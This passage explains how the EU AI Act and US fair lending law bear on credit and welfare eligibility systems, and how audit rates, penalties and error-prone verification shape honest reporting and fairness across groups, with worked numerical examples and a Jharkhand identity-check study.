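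The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness (except to detect financial fraud) and those that public authorities use to decide who can get essential benefits. Providers must manage risks, examine training data for bias, keep logs and allow for human oversight. If a system keeps learning after its release, providers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs, one way that retraining goes wrong. Public bodies and lenders must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights before they use such a system.

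These duties do not apply yet, because amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The start date for credit and benefit systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Some existing systems also have a grace period (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

### What the law allows on group membership

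Setting a separate threshold for each group would remove many of the errors in the two-group examples, but US law bars lenders from treating applicants differently because of traits such as race, religion, national origin, sex or marital status, though certain scoring systems may consider age. Regulation B also generally stops lenders from asking about race or sex, with exceptions such as home loans, so a lender often cannot measure the gap between groups directly.

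The Act lets lenders set up special programmes for disadvantaged people, which could have offset unequal costs as the subsidies in the earlier models do. The 2026 rule bars for-profit lenders from using certain protected traits in these programmes. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* concludes that for-profit lenders can now hardly offer such programmes.

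EU law still prohibits indirect discrimination, its counterpart to disparate impact, by race or ethnic origin in services and social protection, unless the practice is justified. It also restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and health in automated decisions, but is more lenient about using it to test models. The AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias where strictly necessary, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July amendments extend the legal basis for this kind of processing. An institution could therefore use the data to find out whether its errors fall mostly on one group, but it would usually have to correct them with a rule that applies to everyone.

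### Making honesty the best choice

An institution that can check records does not need to hide the rule or ignore every feature that people can fake. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik, 2020) studies an agency that combines facts it already knows with what people report about themselves. People who lie face no consequences unless the agency audits them, in which case they lose the benefit and receive a penalty.

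Let the benefit be worth 1, the penalty c and the chance of an audit a. A liar keeps the benefit with probability 1 − a and pays the penalty with probability a, so honesty is the best choice if

(1 − a) − ca ≤ 0, which means a ≥ 1/(1 + c)

The agency has to audit one case in five if the penalty is four times the benefit, and every case if there is no penalty beyond losing the benefit.

Georgia's poverty programme shows how demanding verification can be. A couple with two children just above the threshold risked losing 100 lari a month to gain 120 with a false claim. If the gain and the loss both lasted a year, the penalty would be 0.83 times the gain, so the agency would have to catch at least 55% of false claims to deter them. This estimate leaves out the trouble of asking for a new interview and assumes that a false answer always works unless the agency catches it.

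Estornell and colleagues prove that when everyone above a threshold gets the benefit, the best policy is to audit all suspicious claims at the same rate. A claim is suspicious if the person's answers put her over the threshold but the known facts do not rule out a true score below it. Claims that the known facts already prove need no audit. If the agency audited some suspicious claims less often than others, liars would choose the answers it checked least. The problem is harder when places are limited, because whether a lie benefits an applicant also depends on what other applicants report.

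Auditing all suspicious claims at the same rate can still subject one group to more audits than another. Suppose 200 people in each of two groups apply honestly. Government records confirm 150 of the claims in group A but only 50 in group B, whose members more often work informally or rent without a contract. If unconfirmed claims are treated as suspicious and 20% of them are audited, group A faces 10 audits and group B faces 30, although nobody has lied. Who gets a tax audit also depends partly on what the authority can check cheaply.

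Checks can also encourage improvement. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) gives an example in which a loan applicant can earn a qualification at a cost of 0.6 or overstate her assets at a cost of 0.2. Being caught costs her another 2, which covers the lost loan and the penalty. If the lender detects 5% of false asset claims, lying has an expected cost of 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so she lies. If it detects 40%, the expected cost is 1.0, so she earns the qualification instead. The lender can then keep using assets as a feature. Without checks, strategy-robust rules would have had to discount assets, which would disadvantage honest applicants with savings.

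### The burden of proof

Estornell and colleagues assume that an audit always finds the truth. Real audits sometimes wrongly find that honest people lied, when they may only have lost a document or missed a letter. Suppose 1,000 honest people claim a benefit worth 1, and 5% of their audits wrongly find a lie. The table compares three policies that deter lying equally well according to the formula above.

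| Penalty | Audit rate | Honest people audited | Wrongly punished | Loss to each of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 500 | 25 | 2 |
| 4 | 20% | 200 | 10 | 5 |
| 9 | 10% | 100 | 5 | 10 |

The total loss is 50 in every row, but the last policy needs a fifth as many audits as the first and concentrates the loss on five people. An agency that counts only its own costs will prefer the last policy. If a loss of 10 does a poor family more than five times the harm of a loss of 2, society should prefer the first. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that this disagreement arises more generally between an institution that does not bear the harm of false accusations and a planner who does. They also show that when audits can be wrong, the best level of auditing is the lowest one that deters lying, because further audits only hurt honest people.

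Wrong findings are unlikely to be spread evenly. If audits fail 2% of honest people in group A and 10% in group B, because B's members have fewer papers, auditing 200 honest people in each group wrongly punishes 4 in A and 20 in B. An agency can spare people some of the paperwork by looking up their records itself, as Colombia does when it compares poverty scores with health and pension databases. But this helps least where records are incomplete. American birth records, for example, omit the fathers of many children whom Black taxpayers claim on their tax returns.

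*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) measured the burden that a new identity check placed on people entitled to subsidised grain in the Indian state of Jharkhand. The government began to require biometric proof of identity when families collected their rations. It introduced the requirement in randomly chosen areas first, in an experiment that covered 15 million beneficiaries.

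The identity check alone did not reduce the amount of grain that went missing. Such a check cannot stop a shopkeeper from giving a genuine customer too little. It made collecting rations slightly more costly for the average family, and beneficiaries who had not previously registered an ID received 10% less. The government later used the electronic records to decide how much grain to allocate. Losses then fell sharply, but so did the amount that families received. The evidence on this later change is weaker because the state did not introduce it at random.
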